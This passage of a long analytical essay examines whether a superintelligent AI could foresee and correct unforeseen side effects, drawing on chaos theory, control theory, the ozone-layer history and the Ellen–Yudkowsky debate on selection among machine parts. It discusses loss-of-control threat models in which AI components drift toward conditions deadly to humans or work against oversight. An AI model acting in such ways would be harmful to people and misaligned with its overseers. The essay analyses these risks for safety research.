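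Landry adds that stacking control processes doesn't help, because none of them can account for what its designers left out. The Boeing example doesn't quite support this, because the text message and the bad day could cause an accident only through missing bolts. Someone who checked for the bolts wouldn't need to model the workers' private lives. A model can leave out most of the world if everything it omits has to act through a few quantities that it includes. It is hard to know what those quantities are, and nobody has a complete list for the Earth's soils and oceans.

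Testing the real system might reveal an omitted variable that nobody thought of, which is the appeal of Rutt's proposal on The Jim Rutt Show to test an AI with a million questions. But Landry's worry about outputs that change later inputs applies here too, because it means testers can't know in advance which features to measure. Suppose the AI passes all million tests, but ten years later half of the situations it faces are of a new kind. The tests provide almost no evidence about that half, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 50%. Chemical tests have the same weakness, because an AI could show that a gas is harmless to today's soil, but sixty years of exposure might change that soil.

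Rutt also compared AI to a bridge, which engineers can make safe enough even though nobody can guarantee it won't fall down. Landry answered that equations predict how a bridge will behave, and that nothing similar exists for AI. But bridge equations can leave something out. Rutt mentioned the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which twisted itself apart in a moderate wind in 1940. Its designers had allowed for the wind's steady push but not for how it could make a light deck twist. Designers now test for this, which shows that engineers can discover a missing variable and add it, though in this case they learned about it from a collapse.

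### Can a tiny error in the equations ruin a forecast?

Frigg and colleagues argue that even a small omission can be disastrous. They imagine a pond where r is the density of fish as a fraction of the maximum. A forecaster believes next week's density will be 4r(1 − r). The true law has a small extra term, which changes the result by at most 0.005. If the density is 0.3, the forecaster predicts 0.84 and the true law gives about 0.837.

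The forecaster knows that the pond is chaotic, so he calculates probabilities from 1,024 slightly different starting values instead of making a single prediction. His probabilities are close to the true ones after two weeks and still fairly close after four. After eight weeks, the two distributions don't overlap, so he considers what actually happens almost impossible. Frigg and colleagues repeated this with 2,048 random starting points. At eight weeks, the forecaster's probabilities were about right in only a quarter of the cases, and almost half were as bad as in the first example. When he ran a casino with odds based on his four-week forecasts, it always went bankrupt within 40 rounds.

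The casino survived once he stopped giving any outcome a chance below 20%. This remedy would be awkward for a controller that must show that the risk of extinction is tiny, because the controller could never certify a risk below its own minimum. But some bounds don't depend on these probabilities. Frigg and colleagues accept that the density in the model always stays between zero and one. They also found that the two forecasts became similar again after 16 weeks, as both approached the pond's long-run statistics. They warn that this won't happen in every system, and that the climate's long-run statistics are changing.

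Nabergall and colleagues deny that the fish pond is typical. They prove that if closeness is measured by the largest error in a single step, any change to the equation counts as small once it is multiplied by a small enough number. Some nearby equations can therefore be expected to give terrible forecasts, while others stay accurate forever. Frigg and colleagues also appeal to structural instability, meaning that some arbitrarily small change to the equations would alter the overall pattern of behaviour. The critics answer that this instability doesn't show how large the resulting errors are or how often they occur. Models of the solar system are structurally unstable, but astronomers use them to make excellent predictions.

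Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail and that structural instability limits forecasts in principle. But the 2014 paper concedes that there is no rigorous proof that the probabilities generally diverge, only arguments that make it plausible. The critics have the better case on how common the problem is. Climate modellers report that small adjustments to their models usually have little effect on the long-run statistics.

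Both sides agree that models can go badly wrong when they leave out real physics. Nabergall and colleagues give the example of the ozone hole, which appears in a model only if the model includes chemical reactions on the surfaces of clouds high above the poles. Without those reactions, a modeller could have tried every possible starting state and never seen the hole. In *Escape from model land* (2019), Thompson and Smith recommend basing decisions on the best estimates of real-world quantities rather than on results that are optimal only inside a simulation.

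### Which side effects can an AI forecast?

An AI can best forecast totals and planet-wide averages that depend on known physics. Suppose its chip factories vent 1,000 tonnes a year of a trace gas whose molecules last an average of 50 years in the air. The amount in the atmosphere rises from zero towards 50,000 tonnes but never exceeds it, as long as the lifetime stays the same and there are no other sources. That limit is about one part in 100 billion of the atmosphere by mass, and calculating it doesn't require predicting the winds. The planet's average response to a slow build-up of greenhouse gases is also predictable, but with a wider margin of error.

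Changes in regional rainfall and storms are harder to predict. An AI might be able to give a broad range for them, but a precise probability for a particular valley in 2080 would deserve little trust.

There is much less basis for predicting what happens with tipping points, with microbes or machines that copy themselves, and with living things exposed to something new. Past a tipping point, feedback that had damped a change can start to amplify it. The total amount of something that copies itself is not fixed, and organisms may respond in ways that no model includes. The trace gas's concentration is easy to forecast, but its effect on soil bacteria depends on biology that the calculation leaves out.

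## Can an AI correct harms it did not foresee?

An AI that can't foresee what its trace gas will do to soil bacteria could still test the soil every year and stop venting the gas if the bacteria declined. Engineers call this feedback control: repeatedly measuring a system and correcting deviations. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C this way without a weather forecast. It turns on the heat whether the room is cold because of a frost or an open window.

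Feedback control needs prediction only as far ahead as the next correction. Even if errors double every day, a controller that measures and corrects once a day only has to deal with an error that has doubled once. It can continue for centuries, as long as its corrections keep working.

### Steering a chaotic system

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that chaos can make a system easier to steer. A chaotic system contains infinitely many repeating patterns, but it never settles into any of them because small deviations grow. Their method is to wait until the system comes close to a desirable pattern and then hold it there with small nudges. Small nudges are enough because a chaotic system responds strongly to them.

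In a fish pond like the one Frigg and colleagues imagined, a density of x this week becomes ax(1 − x) next week. Khovanov, Khovanova and McClintock use this equation in *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization* with a = 3.8, which makes it chaotic. One density, x* = 1 − 1/a, or about 0.737, would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. Near x*, each week multiplies the deviation from x* by 2 − a, or −1.8, so the density moves to the other side of x* and ends up almost twice as far away.

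Now suppose the pond's keeper can change a slightly by feeding the fish more or less. If the density is ε above x* and the keeper changes a by Δa, next week's deviation is roughly

−1.8ε + x*(1 − x*)Δa

Since x*(1 − x*) is about 0.194, the keeper can cancel the deviation by choosing Δa = 9.3ε. A density of 0.742 is 0.005 too high, so the keeper raises a by about 0.046, or little more than 1%. Without this adjustment, next week's density would be 0.728, which is 0.009 too low. With it, the error is 0.0002, and another adjustment the week after reduces it to less than a millionth.

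The keeper never looks more than a week ahead and doesn't need the equation. Ott and colleagues explain how to use past measurements alone to estimate the target, the growth of deviations and the effect of a nudge.

Within months, physicists had used the method on a metal ribbon that becomes stiffer or softer in a magnetic field. The ribbon swayed chaotically, but by slightly adjusting the field they could make it repeat its motion every cycle or every two cycles, and switch between the two at will. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) also reviews experiments on lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart.

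The keeper can't start using this method until the density comes close to x* by itself, and Ott and colleagues found that the wait gets longer as the permitted nudges get smaller. The nudges also have to continue. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd simulated the same equation with a slightly lower value of a. The system stayed near the target for 100 steps, but it became unstable again as soon as they switched the control off.

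Random disturbances can also break the control. Khovanov and colleagues found that under the method of Ott and colleagues, a single large disturbance typically causes failure, with no warning. Under a second method, which leaves part of each deviation in place, failures built up over several steps, and a well-timed extra push made them much rarer.

These experiments involved fairly simple systems. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still considered it an open question how to control patterns that spread across space, and the atmosphere is an enormous system with such patterns. An AI might never be able to hold the world's weather to a chosen pattern, but it wouldn't need to, because people can survive a wide range of weather.

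### How much information does control need?

Suppose the keeper knows only that the pond's deviation from x* lies in an interval of width w. A week later, the interval is 1.8 times as wide. A message of R bits can distinguish at most 2^R cases, so it can narrow the interval to 1.8w/2^R at best. The keeper's uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R is greater than 1.8.

The data-rate theorem extends this to systems with many unstable directions. Let μᵢ be the factor by which deviations in direction i grow at each step. To stabilise the system, the controller must receive R bits per step, where

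R > Σ log₂|μᵢ|

and the sum covers only the directions in which deviations grow. For the pond, log₂ 1.8 is about 0.85, so one yes-or-no message a week is enough.

The required information rate is often low. If a system had a million unstable directions and errors in each doubled daily, the controller would need slightly more than a million bits a day, or about 12 bits per second. But the theorem only concerns information, and doesn't guarantee that the sensors are in the right places or that the controller can act on all million directions.

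The formula applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and to small deviations in others. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, proved that keeping certain chaotic systems within a region requires information at a rate of at least the system's total instability minus the part that doesn't push it out of the region. If the system can settle into a stable pattern inside the region, the controller needs no continuing flow of information. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) likewise treats holding such a system at a point and keeping it within a region as fundamentally different problems.

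Ellen defines safety as keeping conditions within the range that humans need, so an AI would have to counter only the instabilities that could push conditions out of that range. For example, the atmosphere's chaos constantly changes where it will rain next month, but hardly affects whether the air contains enough oxygen.

Unreliable messages are a greater worry over several centuries. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that if a controller's link can garble any message, the probability of a large deviation may fall no faster than a power law in the deviation's size. Suppose deviations double at every step without a correction, and each message independently has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Ten failures in a row would let a deviation grow about a thousandfold, but the chance of any particular ten messages all failing is only 10⁻³⁰. That figure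 would not apply if a single software fault could silence the sensors for ten steps, so shared faults would be a greater danger to an AI's control than random ones.

Some corrections need very little information. Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty about that system, beyond the most it could remove without measuring anything. A hand brake, for example, works without any measurement of the car. Closing a factory stops its emissions, whether or not anyone knows which of them are harmful.

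### Does an AI need a response for every disturbance?

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied control in machines and living things, set out the law of requisite variety. As *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) summarises it, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of possible disturbances divided by the number of responses the controller has. If there are 12 possible disturbances and the controller has three responses, there will be at least four outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the controller needs 12 responses.

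An AI may not need a different response for every unforeseen side effect. Ashby's law of requisite variety says that more varied disturbances require more varied responses, but it assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response stays the same. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, yet it copes with any number of causes of cold because they all lower the temperature. Likewise, an AI that was making a trace gas could stop making it whether the gas harmed bacteria, bees or lungs.

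In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use Ashby's law to analyze how people could lose control because of AI. They distinguish what a system is capable of (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety). A heater powerful enough for a blizzard doesn't help if its settings never let it run at full power. Timing matters too, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless.

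They also describe a trade-off between variety and alignment. If an AI ran a million factories, it might give each one's control software more freedom so the software could respond quickly to local problems. But this would also give the software more ways to work against the AI's overall goals.

Chin and colleagues conclude that nobody has absolute control, because no system can counter every possible disturbance. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which doesn't require certainty. Occasional failure is acceptable for most goals, but the standard for reliability has to be much stricter when a failure could mean extinction.

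### Must a good controller contain a model of the world?

Ellen lists "Good Regulators" among the possible limits on modelling, referring to Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Taken literally, the theorem could mean that an AI needs a complete model of the Earth to keep the planet habitable. Chin and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment.

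Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state of a system. The state and the response together determine the outcome, and a regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. If a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state, and these lead to different outcomes, it could do better by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. An optimal regulator therefore always gets the same outcome from a given state, and the simplest way to do that is to always give the same response.

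In this theorem, "model" means only that the system's state determines the regulator's response. A thermostat qualifies, because it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The theorem doesn't show that a regulator must contain a simulation of the world, or that a regulator is unsafe if it performs below the best possible level. Better models would surely help an AI, but the theorem doesn't prove that it needs a complete one.

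### What correction requires

To correct a physical harm that it didn't foresee, an AI needs four things:

1. A sensor for the harm. It doesn't have to reveal the cause, but it has to show that something is wrong, and the AI has to recognise the signal. Chin and colleagues mention an Uber test car that detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it killed her in 2018, but failed to classify her as a pedestrian.
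2. A delay shorter than the damage. The AI has to measure, decide and act before the harm becomes fatal.
3. Enough power to act, in the right place. A firefighter with plenty of water can't save a house that the hose doesn't reach.
4. Reversibility. The damage must heal or be repairable, or at least stop short of a fatal level once the AI removes the cause.

If a harm grows exponentially, the formula for the prediction horizon also gives the time available for correction. The smallest amount the sensors can detect replaces the starting error, and the amount at which the harm becomes irreversible replaces the error that ruins the forecast. Suppose an engineered microbe escapes and doubles every day, and the sensors detect it at a millionth of the irreversible level. The AI then has about 20 days to stop it. Sensors a thousand times more sensitive would add only ten days. A gas that builds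 up by the same amount each year is much easier to deal with, because detecting it at a millionth of the dangerous level leaves almost the whole build-up period for a response.

People notice some harms only after much of the damage has become unavoidable. Asbestos typically causes cancer decades after people breathe it in, so an AI that waited for them to fall ill would be too late to protect those already exposed. Learning from mistakes also works only if people survive the first one. As Ellen points out, humanity can't find out whether an AI is safe by waiting to see if everyone dies. The AI would have to catch a lethal effect earlier.

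### The ozone layer

People have already corrected one planet-wide side effect. In the early 1970s, about forty years after chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were introduced, the British scientist James Lovelock detected one of them in the air over the Atlantic. He used an instrument he had invented, which could measure a few parts per trillion. He saw no conceivable hazard in what he found.

The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland wondered where the gases would eventually go. In 1974 they warned that CFCs are too stable to break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

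Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light that damages DNA.

This warning was a forecast, because nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. It led the United States and a few other countries to ban most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but other uses kept growing. Meanwhile, the US National Research Council lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer CFCs would eventually destroy, from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% by 1984.

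In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this ozone hole, because the models left out the chemistry on polar clouds. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors.

Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had firmly established the cause of the ozone hole. It initially required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required an almost complete phase-out. The 2022 international scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, if countries keep to the treaty.

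All four conditions for correction held, but some only narrowly. The sensors existed partly by luck. Lovelock hadn't built his instrument to look for threats to ozone, and the British team had been measuring Antarctic ozone from the ground since the 1950s with no particular reason to expect a hole. The treaty came nearly sixty years after the first CFCs, which was soon enough only because the damage built up slowly. In a NASA simulation published in 2009, two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065 without any controls.

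Governments had the power to act because a few companies made the ozone-depleting gases and could develop substitutes. The damage was reversible because sunlight constantly makes new ozone. Still, some CFCs last about a century in the air, and nobody has a practical way to remove them faster.

The outcome also depended on luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He argued that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds, a catastrophic ozone hole could have formed everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before scientists were prepared for it.

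A superintelligence that cared about the ozone layer would do better than humans did in some ways. It could place sensors all over the world, and it wouldn't need thirteen years to get from a warning to a treaty. But it might build much faster. If it released sixty years' worth of CFCs in two years, the gases would still take several years to reach the upper stratosphere, so most of the damage would appear after the AI had finished releasing them.

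The ozone case shows that people can correct a planet-wide harm, but we can't infer from it how often correction would work against harms that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

### Does an AI have to track everything?

In *The Control Problem*, Ellen argues that an AI's control signals would be a "tiny, tiny subset" of all the physical signals in its environment. The AI could therefore track and influence only a small share of its effects, and couldn't even control most of the interactions among its own components. Ellen also expects errors to accumulate over time, in addition to the gaps that multiply across the five steps.

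The claim about control signals is true, but it doesn't show that control will fail. A room of 50 cubic metres contains more than 10²⁷ air molecules, and a thermostat keeps it warm with a one-bit signal. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who can use a dog to move a whole flock without directing each sheep. The share of effects under control matters less than whether the remaining effects can make the Earth uninhabitable.

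Compounding gaps are a more serious concern, but the earlier figure of about 5% getting through all five steps was for a single pass, and the AI repeats the loop. If an effect persists and each pass has an independent 5% chance of missing it, the chance that it escapes five passes is about one in three million. However, the passes may not be independent. For example, if no sensor can detect a certain substance, the AI will miss it on every pass.

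Errors accumulate only if the AI doesn't measure them. When a navigator estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading, the error grows every day, but taking a bearing from a lighthouse removes most of it at once.

An AI could miss fewer harms by monitoring what people need, rather than everything that might affect those needs. An unforeseen effect can kill everyone only by acting on something people's bodies need, such as air, water, food or a tolerable temperature, or by harming the body directly, as radiation and disease do. Regular checks on people, crops and wildlife could reveal a problem even if its cause was unknown. Similarly, scientists monitoring the atmosphere noticed in 2018 that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

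Such checks come late in the chain of causes, so they would fail against a harm that spreads very quickly or stays hidden for decades. The AI needs to guard against every way a harm could become irreversible before anyone noticed it, though it doesn't need to track all its effects. Nobody has shown that this is possible, but Ellen hasn't ruled it out. It would be harder still if selection favoured effects that escape detection.

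### Avoiding what can't be controlled

Critics of Heninger's pinball essay replied that limits on prediction don't necessarily limit performance. Professional players already avoid the chaotic part of the table, and someone not bound by the rules could guide the ball with a magnet or rebuild the table. On this view, good control often means avoiding chaotic situations or redesigning them.

The data-rate theorem supports part of this reply. In Heninger's example, prediction fails after about 12 bounces because errors grow at least fivefold with each one. If the growth is close to fivefold, a player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need only slightly more than log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits of information per bounce to keep it on course indefinitely.

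The critics also pointed out that a fast controller can manage with poor predictions and weak corrections. In experimental fusion reactors, for example, magnetic fields confine a turbulent plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. The control systems adjust the fields so quickly that most deviations have little time to grow, even though the systems don't predict the turbulence in detail. The plasma still escapes occasionally.

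An AI could similarly redesign its own factories. It could store the trace gas in sealed tanks and watch the pressure gauges, instead of venting the gas and testing soil on every continent. It would then have to understand how tanks leak, which is much easier than understanding how every ecosystem responds to the gas. This would cost more, so whether the AI does it depends on how much it is willing to hold back.

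But an AI can't avoid a danger it doesn't recognise, and a redesign can introduce a new danger. CFCs were designed to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. Sealed tanks are a safer kind of redesign because they keep the gas away from everything, including things nobody thought to test.

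## Do unforeseen effects tend to add up to harm?

However well an AI monitors the world, it will have many small effects that it neither foresees nor corrects. These might cancel out. For example, if one factory makes the air slightly drier and another makes it slightly damper, people may never notice a change. Small effects are much more dangerous if most push in the same harmful direction.

Suppose each side effect moves some condition that people depend on by one unit, up or down, and people die if it gets 1,000 units from where it started. If up and down are equally likely, reaching that limit takes a million effects on average. If 51% of the effects push the same way, it takes about 50,000.

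So unbiased effects take longer to cause harm, but they are safe in the long run only if something pulls the condition back toward its starting point. Suppose nature or the AI removes 1% of the deviation after each effect. Unbiased effects then typically leave the condition about 7 units from its starting point, and it has practically no chance of reaching 1,000. With the 51% bias, the condition fluctuates around a point just 2 units from the start. A harmful bias is therefore dangerous only if it is stronger than whatever opposes it.

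### Do unknown consequences cancel out?

Philosophers have a similar debate about the consequences of ordinary actions. Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, raised the problem as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, he argues that many actions affect who is born, since even a short delay can lead a couple to conceive a different child, with different descendants. The consequences we can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean". Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

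The usual reply is that such possibilities cancel out in expectation. If you save a drowning child, one of the child's descendants might be a tyrant, but a descendant might just as easily stop one. You have no evidence either way, so only the life you save should affect your decision. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, defends this reply against four objections from Lenman. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can independently justify the assumption that these possibilities cancel out, but argues that any practical reasoning would be impossible without it.

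Hilary Greaves (2016) accepts that the effects cancel out in simple cases like this one, but not where we have reasons to expect tendencies toward both good and harm and can't tell which is stronger. For example, a charity that hands out mosquito nets may change the size of a country's population, which could do good in some ways and harm in others. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects this distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

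If we knew nothing about a superintelligence's unforeseen effects, they wouldn't count for or against building it, because they might prevent a deadly pandemic as easily as cause one. This wouldn't limit the risk, though, since a 10% chance that the AI kills everyone isn't reduced by an equal chance that it saves everyone from something else.

Ellen and Landry think there is a reason to expect harm, but an aligned AI's efforts to protect people are a reason to expect the opposite. This is therefore one of Greaves's difficult cases, and we have to compare the two tendencies.

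### Are people easier to harm than to help?

In *The Control Problem*, Ellen expects harm partly because there are many more ways to break the systems that keep people alive than to improve them. In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher made a similar point about random mutations, and we can apply his geometric argument to random changes to the environment.

Suppose people's wellbeing depends on n independent conditions, such as temperature and humidity, and these are currently a distance d from ideal. A random change of size r helps only if it brings the conditions closer to ideal. If n is large, the chance of this is roughly the chance that a value drawn from a bell curve is more than r√n/(2d) standard deviations above the mean. With 100 conditions, a change of size d/100 helps 48% of the time, a change of size d/10 helps 31% of the time, and a change of size d helps less than once in a million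 times.

So Ellen is right about large random changes, but small ones are almost as likely to help as to harm. Harmful changes also usually aren't lethal, since people live in both Siberia and the Sahara. An aligned AI's large changes wouldn't be random either, because it would avoid the ones it knew to be harmful. The fragility of life is a good reason for an AI to avoid big changes it doesn't understand, but it doesn't show that small changes will add up and kill everyone.

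### How selection could make effects harmful

Ellen's main reason is natural selection among the AI's own parts. *The Control Problem* describes a process that works roughly as follows:

1. Machine parts wear out, so a self-sufficient AI has to keep making new ones. It is really a changing population of chips, robots, factories and pieces of code.
2. These parts vary. The AI learns new code, builds new hardware and connects old parts in new ways.
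3. The parts also differ in how they affect their surroundings. Some of these effects happen to make the AI more likely to keep, repair or copy the parts that cause them.
4. Such parts become more common, although nobody planned it.
5. The AI removes the harmful ones it notices, but the ones it misses keep spreading.
6. Machines and people need different conditions, so the surroundings gradually become better for machines and deadly for people.

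For example, one version of a factory's control software might happen to dry the air around the factory, so that its chips corrode more slowly. If the AI copies the software from its most reliable factories, it will unknowingly copy the drying effect too.

Suppose this version spreads 1% faster per generation than the alternatives and starts in one factory in a million. It would take about 1,400 generations to reach half of the factories. If a generation is the five years it takes the AI to rebuild its factories, that would take about 7,000 years. If the AI copies the code to new machines every day, it would take less than four years.

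Ellen argues that machines and people need different conditions, because making chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C and computers run best when very cold. Human cells would burn at one extreme and freeze at the other. But a furnace only has to be hot inside, and people live safely near chip factories today. Ellen accepts that an AI could control temperature and pressure locally, but says machines have innumerable other needs that it couldn't control. In the comments, Ellen lists low oxygen, low water and toxic chemicals. Oxygen and water do corrode machinery, so the conflict is real, but an AI could protect its machinery with paint or a sealed room.

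### Why machines might not evolve

Sixteen years before Ellen's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued that competition between things that copy themselves isn't enough to produce significant evolution. The argument uses an equation from the geneticist George Price:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

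Relative fitness is how often something gets copied compared with the average. The covariance is large if the characteristic varies a lot and the things that have more of it get copied much more often. An AI can shrink the covariance by making its parts nearly identical. If each extra unit of the characteristic adds the same amount to fitness, reducing the variation tenfold slows evolution a hundredfold, because the parts then differ ten times less both in the characteristic and in how often they get copied.

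The word "relative" also matters. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that saves its whole species from extinction but doesn't become more common, because it helps individuals that lack it just as much. Similarly, selection wouldn't favour a machine part that dried the air of the entire planet, because that would help all the other parts too. It would favour a part that dried the air inside its own factory, which doesn't harm anyone.

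This is a serious problem for step 6. A process that spreads because of a local advantage can still have planet-wide by-products. More than two billion years ago, bacteria filled the air with oxygen, a waste product of photosynthesis that was poisonous to much of the life around them. Photosynthesis spread because it fed the bacteria, regardless of what its waste did to the air. Selection among machines could also spread a process with a deadly by-product, but it wouldn't tend to produce by-products that make the planet more suitable for machines.

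Yudkowsky adds that characteristics have to be inherited accurately over many generations. Corporations compete and sometimes spin off new ones, but after several generations, the spin-offs hardly resemble the original. Nanodevices could copy themselves far more accurately. Yudkowsky endorses a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the devices' copying instructions so that one wrong bit scrambles all of them. A device with an error would then fail instead of passing the error on.

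Some defects could be passed on even when the instructions are correct. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a robot arm with a defect that makes it build other arms with the same defect, despite a correct blueprint. Yudkowsky expects such defects to give very little advantage, and imagines one that lets a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. With that advantage, the defect would take about 44,000 years to spread from one device in a million to half of all devices.

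But evolution can be dangerous without producing anything complicated. In the comments, a reader imagined nanobots that copy themselves until a built-in switch stops them. A single error that broke the switch could start unlimited growth. Yudkowsky's conditions don't rule this out, because they concern the evolution of complex adaptations. To prevent it, an AI would have to stop dangerous errors from being passed on even once.

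### How many copying errors would get through?

An AI can check a copy of a program by comparing the copy's 256-bit hash with the original's. A corrupted copy passes only if its hash happens to match, which has a chance of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

If a trillion machines each made a billion copies a second for 1,000 years, they would make about 3 × 10³¹ copies. Even if every copy were corrupted, the expected number that passed the check would be about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

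Living things are far less accurate. Yudkowsky puts the error rate for DNA at about 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation. A child inherits about six billion letters, and so has about 60 new errors. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has a much smaller genome and makes roughly one error per thousand divisions.

In practice, the check itself is more likely to fail, for example because of a software bug. If one copy in a billion is corrupted and the check silently fails one time in a billion, about 30 trillion corrupted copies get through over the 1,000 years. With three checks that fail independently, the expected number falls to 0.00003. The AI would therefore need several checks that don't share the same faults, but engineers know how to solve the problem of random copying errors.

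In the comments on *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, a later post by Ellen, a reader objected that computers already copy software perfectly all the time. Ellen mostly agrees, and says that if a cosmic ray flips a bit, the error is easy to correct by comparing the copy with the original.

### Changes with no original to compare

Ellen's main answer is that most of the variation in an AI would come from new code and new hardware rather than copying errors. When the AI learns something, it writes new code, which has no original to compare it with. A hash can show that every machine has the same new code, but not that the code is safe. The AI also builds new kinds of hardware, and old parts can behave differently when it connects them in new ways.

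*The Control Problem* argues that Yudkowsky overlooks this and assumes that evolution has to build everything from scratch through small mutations. Selection can also put existing abilities to new uses. Ellen's example is *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. Cats then eat the rats, and the parasite reproduces inside them. The rat is not protected by being far more complex than the parasite.

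Ellen also argues that error checking favours the harmful variants an AI can't detect, because it removes the ones the AI can. Antibiotics similarly kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. However, a check that removes 99% of harmful variants still leaves far fewer of them than no check would. The remaining variants become a growing problem only if they also get copied more often than the harmless alternatives.

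Commenting on *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show*, a forum post about the podcast, one reader argued that an aligned AI in sole control of the world would foresee this danger and wouldn't leave the planet's future to selection. It could also design a successor with such good error correction that it would practically never become corrupted. Ellen replied that monitoring the effects of one piece of code takes several other pieces, whose own effects also need monitoring. It also gets harder to say what counts as an error. A flipped bit is clearly an error, but a slight change in how a neural network reacts to unusual situations may not be.

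Monitors can check each other, so the need to monitor them is less of a problem than it seems. Suppose an AI runs three copies of its monitoring software. Each copy independently fails on one day in a million, and the other two repair it overnight. Two copies would then fail on the same day about once in 900 million years. But these repairs only keep the monitors running as designed. If their standard for safe code is wrong, all three will approve the same dangerous code. The theorems about self-modifying programs don't show whether an AI could overcome this weakness.

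### Who decides what gets copied?

Some biologists share the worry about AI and evolution. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI systems could evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people choose which systems reproduce, while in "ecosystem" scenarios this depends on the environment. According to a press release from HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, AI evolution could be very fast because systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design. The researchers want people to keep absolute control over AI reproduction.

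*The Selfish Machine* is more sceptical. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that AIs in a competitive economy will vary, differ in their success and pass on their characteristics, which are the minimum conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects this to make them selfish. *The Selfish Machine* agrees that markets select among AIs, but says that the minimum conditions alone don't imply selfishness, since selection can work in many ways, with more or less accurate copying, for example. The philosopher Maarten Boudry made a related case in *Domesticated, not feral*, a 2026 reply to Müller and colleagues. Müller and colleagues answered that the threat is too grave to leave to intuition.

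An aligned AI could breed its own parts the way farmers breed cows. Over thousands of years, cows have become tamer and produced more milk because farmers chose which ones reproduced. If the AI decides which parts get copied, the most successful parts will be the ones that do best on its tests. They may have side effects that the tests don't measure, like the software that dries the air. But a part that is good at spreading still can't spread unless it passes the tests or gets around them.

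In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, Ellen argues that no algorithm could "rewrite evolution out of the world", because selection acts on all the code an AI stores. But a breeder doesn't have to abolish selection, only control most of it. The argument depends on whether an AI could correct for selection that harms living things, and Ellen leaves that question for a longer post.

### Objections from readers

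Several readers thought that a superintelligence could manage the problem with backups, as engineers do in complicated systems that rarely fail. Ellen, in the comments on *The Control Problem*, accepts that backups work well in aircraft, but says this is because conditions are stable and engineers know what to protect. A self-sufficient AI would keep changing its own code and hardware until the original safeguards no longer suited it. This is a reason to keep the safeguards and the most dangerous machinery fixed while other parts learn. Ellen doubts that an AI with such constraints could adapt well enough to be self-sufficient, but doesn't show how much constraint would be too much.

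Like Petillo, Ellen denies that a more competent superintelligence could avoid the problem. Ellen argues that greater intelligence requires more components, which give selection more to act on. That is true, but the extra components also give the AI more capacity for monitoring.

Another reader asked why there are still cows in India. Hindus could eat them, but most have refused to for thousands of years, so a society can apparently resist a material temptation for a very long time. Ellen gave several answers:

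- Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short compared with the millions of years over which humans evolved.
- Cows and people need similar surroundings, and people get milk from cows. Self-sufficient machines wouldn't need anything from people.
- Some Indians do slaughter or export cows. Restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, because the exceptions could keep growing until they had killed everyone.

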